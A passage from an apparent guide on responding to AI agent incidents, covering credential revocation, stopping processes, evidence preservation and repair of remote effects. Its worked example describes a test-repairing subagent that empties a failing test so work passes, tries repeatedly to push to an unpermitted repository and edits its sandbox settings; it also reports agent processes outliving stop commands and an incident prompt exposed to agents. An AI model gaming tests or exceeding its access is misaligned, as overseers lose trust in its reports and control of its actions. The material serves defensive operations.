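1. **Revoke the credentials at the broker.** The broker should refuse all further requests from the subagent and from any subagents it started. This comes first because it limits the damage even if the processes keep running. If a credential may have leaked, the operator should also cancel it at the service.
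2. **Stop the processes.** The operator should stop the whole container or virtual machine from outside, then check that nothing is still running.
3. **Preserve the logs.** This includes the transcript and a copy of the sandbox's disk, which may show what led to the action.
4. **Restore the files from a snapshot.** The snapshot has to predate the problem, and the restoration should cover any memory files and shared folders that the subagent could change.
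5. **Repair the remote effects.** A snapshot restores only the files it contains. It cannot withdraw an email, a payment or a push to a code host.

The harness's stop command is not enough for step 2. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code's command reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running in all five runs. Codex CLI stopped the task properly. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them. The operator should also cancel scheduled tasks, since one survived in Claude Code when the session resumed, although it did not run during the test.

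CoSAI's advice to destroy each agent's environment when its task ends conflicts with preserving evidence, so automatic deletion needs an exception for suspended runs. If the sandbox is a virtual machine, the operator can pause it and save its memory before shutting it down.

Evidence from an incident can also be dangerous to agents that read it. After Anthropic's exercise with the stolen cloud credentials, employees discussed the malicious prompt in an internal chat channel that some of the company's agents read. When someone pointed this out, staff added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. An agent that helps investigate an incident should therefore work in its own sandbox, without credentials.

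Some remote effects are permanent. In one of the July incidents, a Claude model published a program that was online for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it in that time. Li and colleagues list rolling back effects that have left the sandbox as an unsolved problem. For irreversible actions, approval beforehand is worth more than a good recovery plan.

### Stopping the test repairer

Suppose the test repairer cannot find the bug, so it empties the failing test, which the rule against deleting test files allows. It pushes the change to the permitted branch, then tries three times to push a matching change to a second repository. The broker refuses each time. Finally, the repairer tries to edit the sandbox's settings, and a fixed rule suspends the repairer.

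The broker stops accepting requests from the test repairer's socket, and the operator cancels its token. The launcher also blocks new test repairers, because the orchestrator might otherwise delegate the same job again. The report reader and the record checker can keep their access if there is no sign that they were involved.

The launcher then stops the test repairer's virtual machine and confirms from the host that it is no longer running. The operator saves the disk, the transcript and the logs. The broker's log shows one accepted push and three refusals. The operator compares the broker's log with the code host's own log, because a fault in the broker could have let a push through without recording it.

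A snapshot from before the run restores the local files, but the emptied test is still on the code host. Somebody has to reverse that change and check whether an automatic build used it. If a build released the code to customers, the operator has to withdraw the release too. The other 11 repositories and the 3 databases need no repair if the logs show no changes to them.

Before trying again, the operator makes the existing billing tests read-only and adds a probe that tries to overwrite one. The new test repairer is also told to report back if it cannot fix the code.
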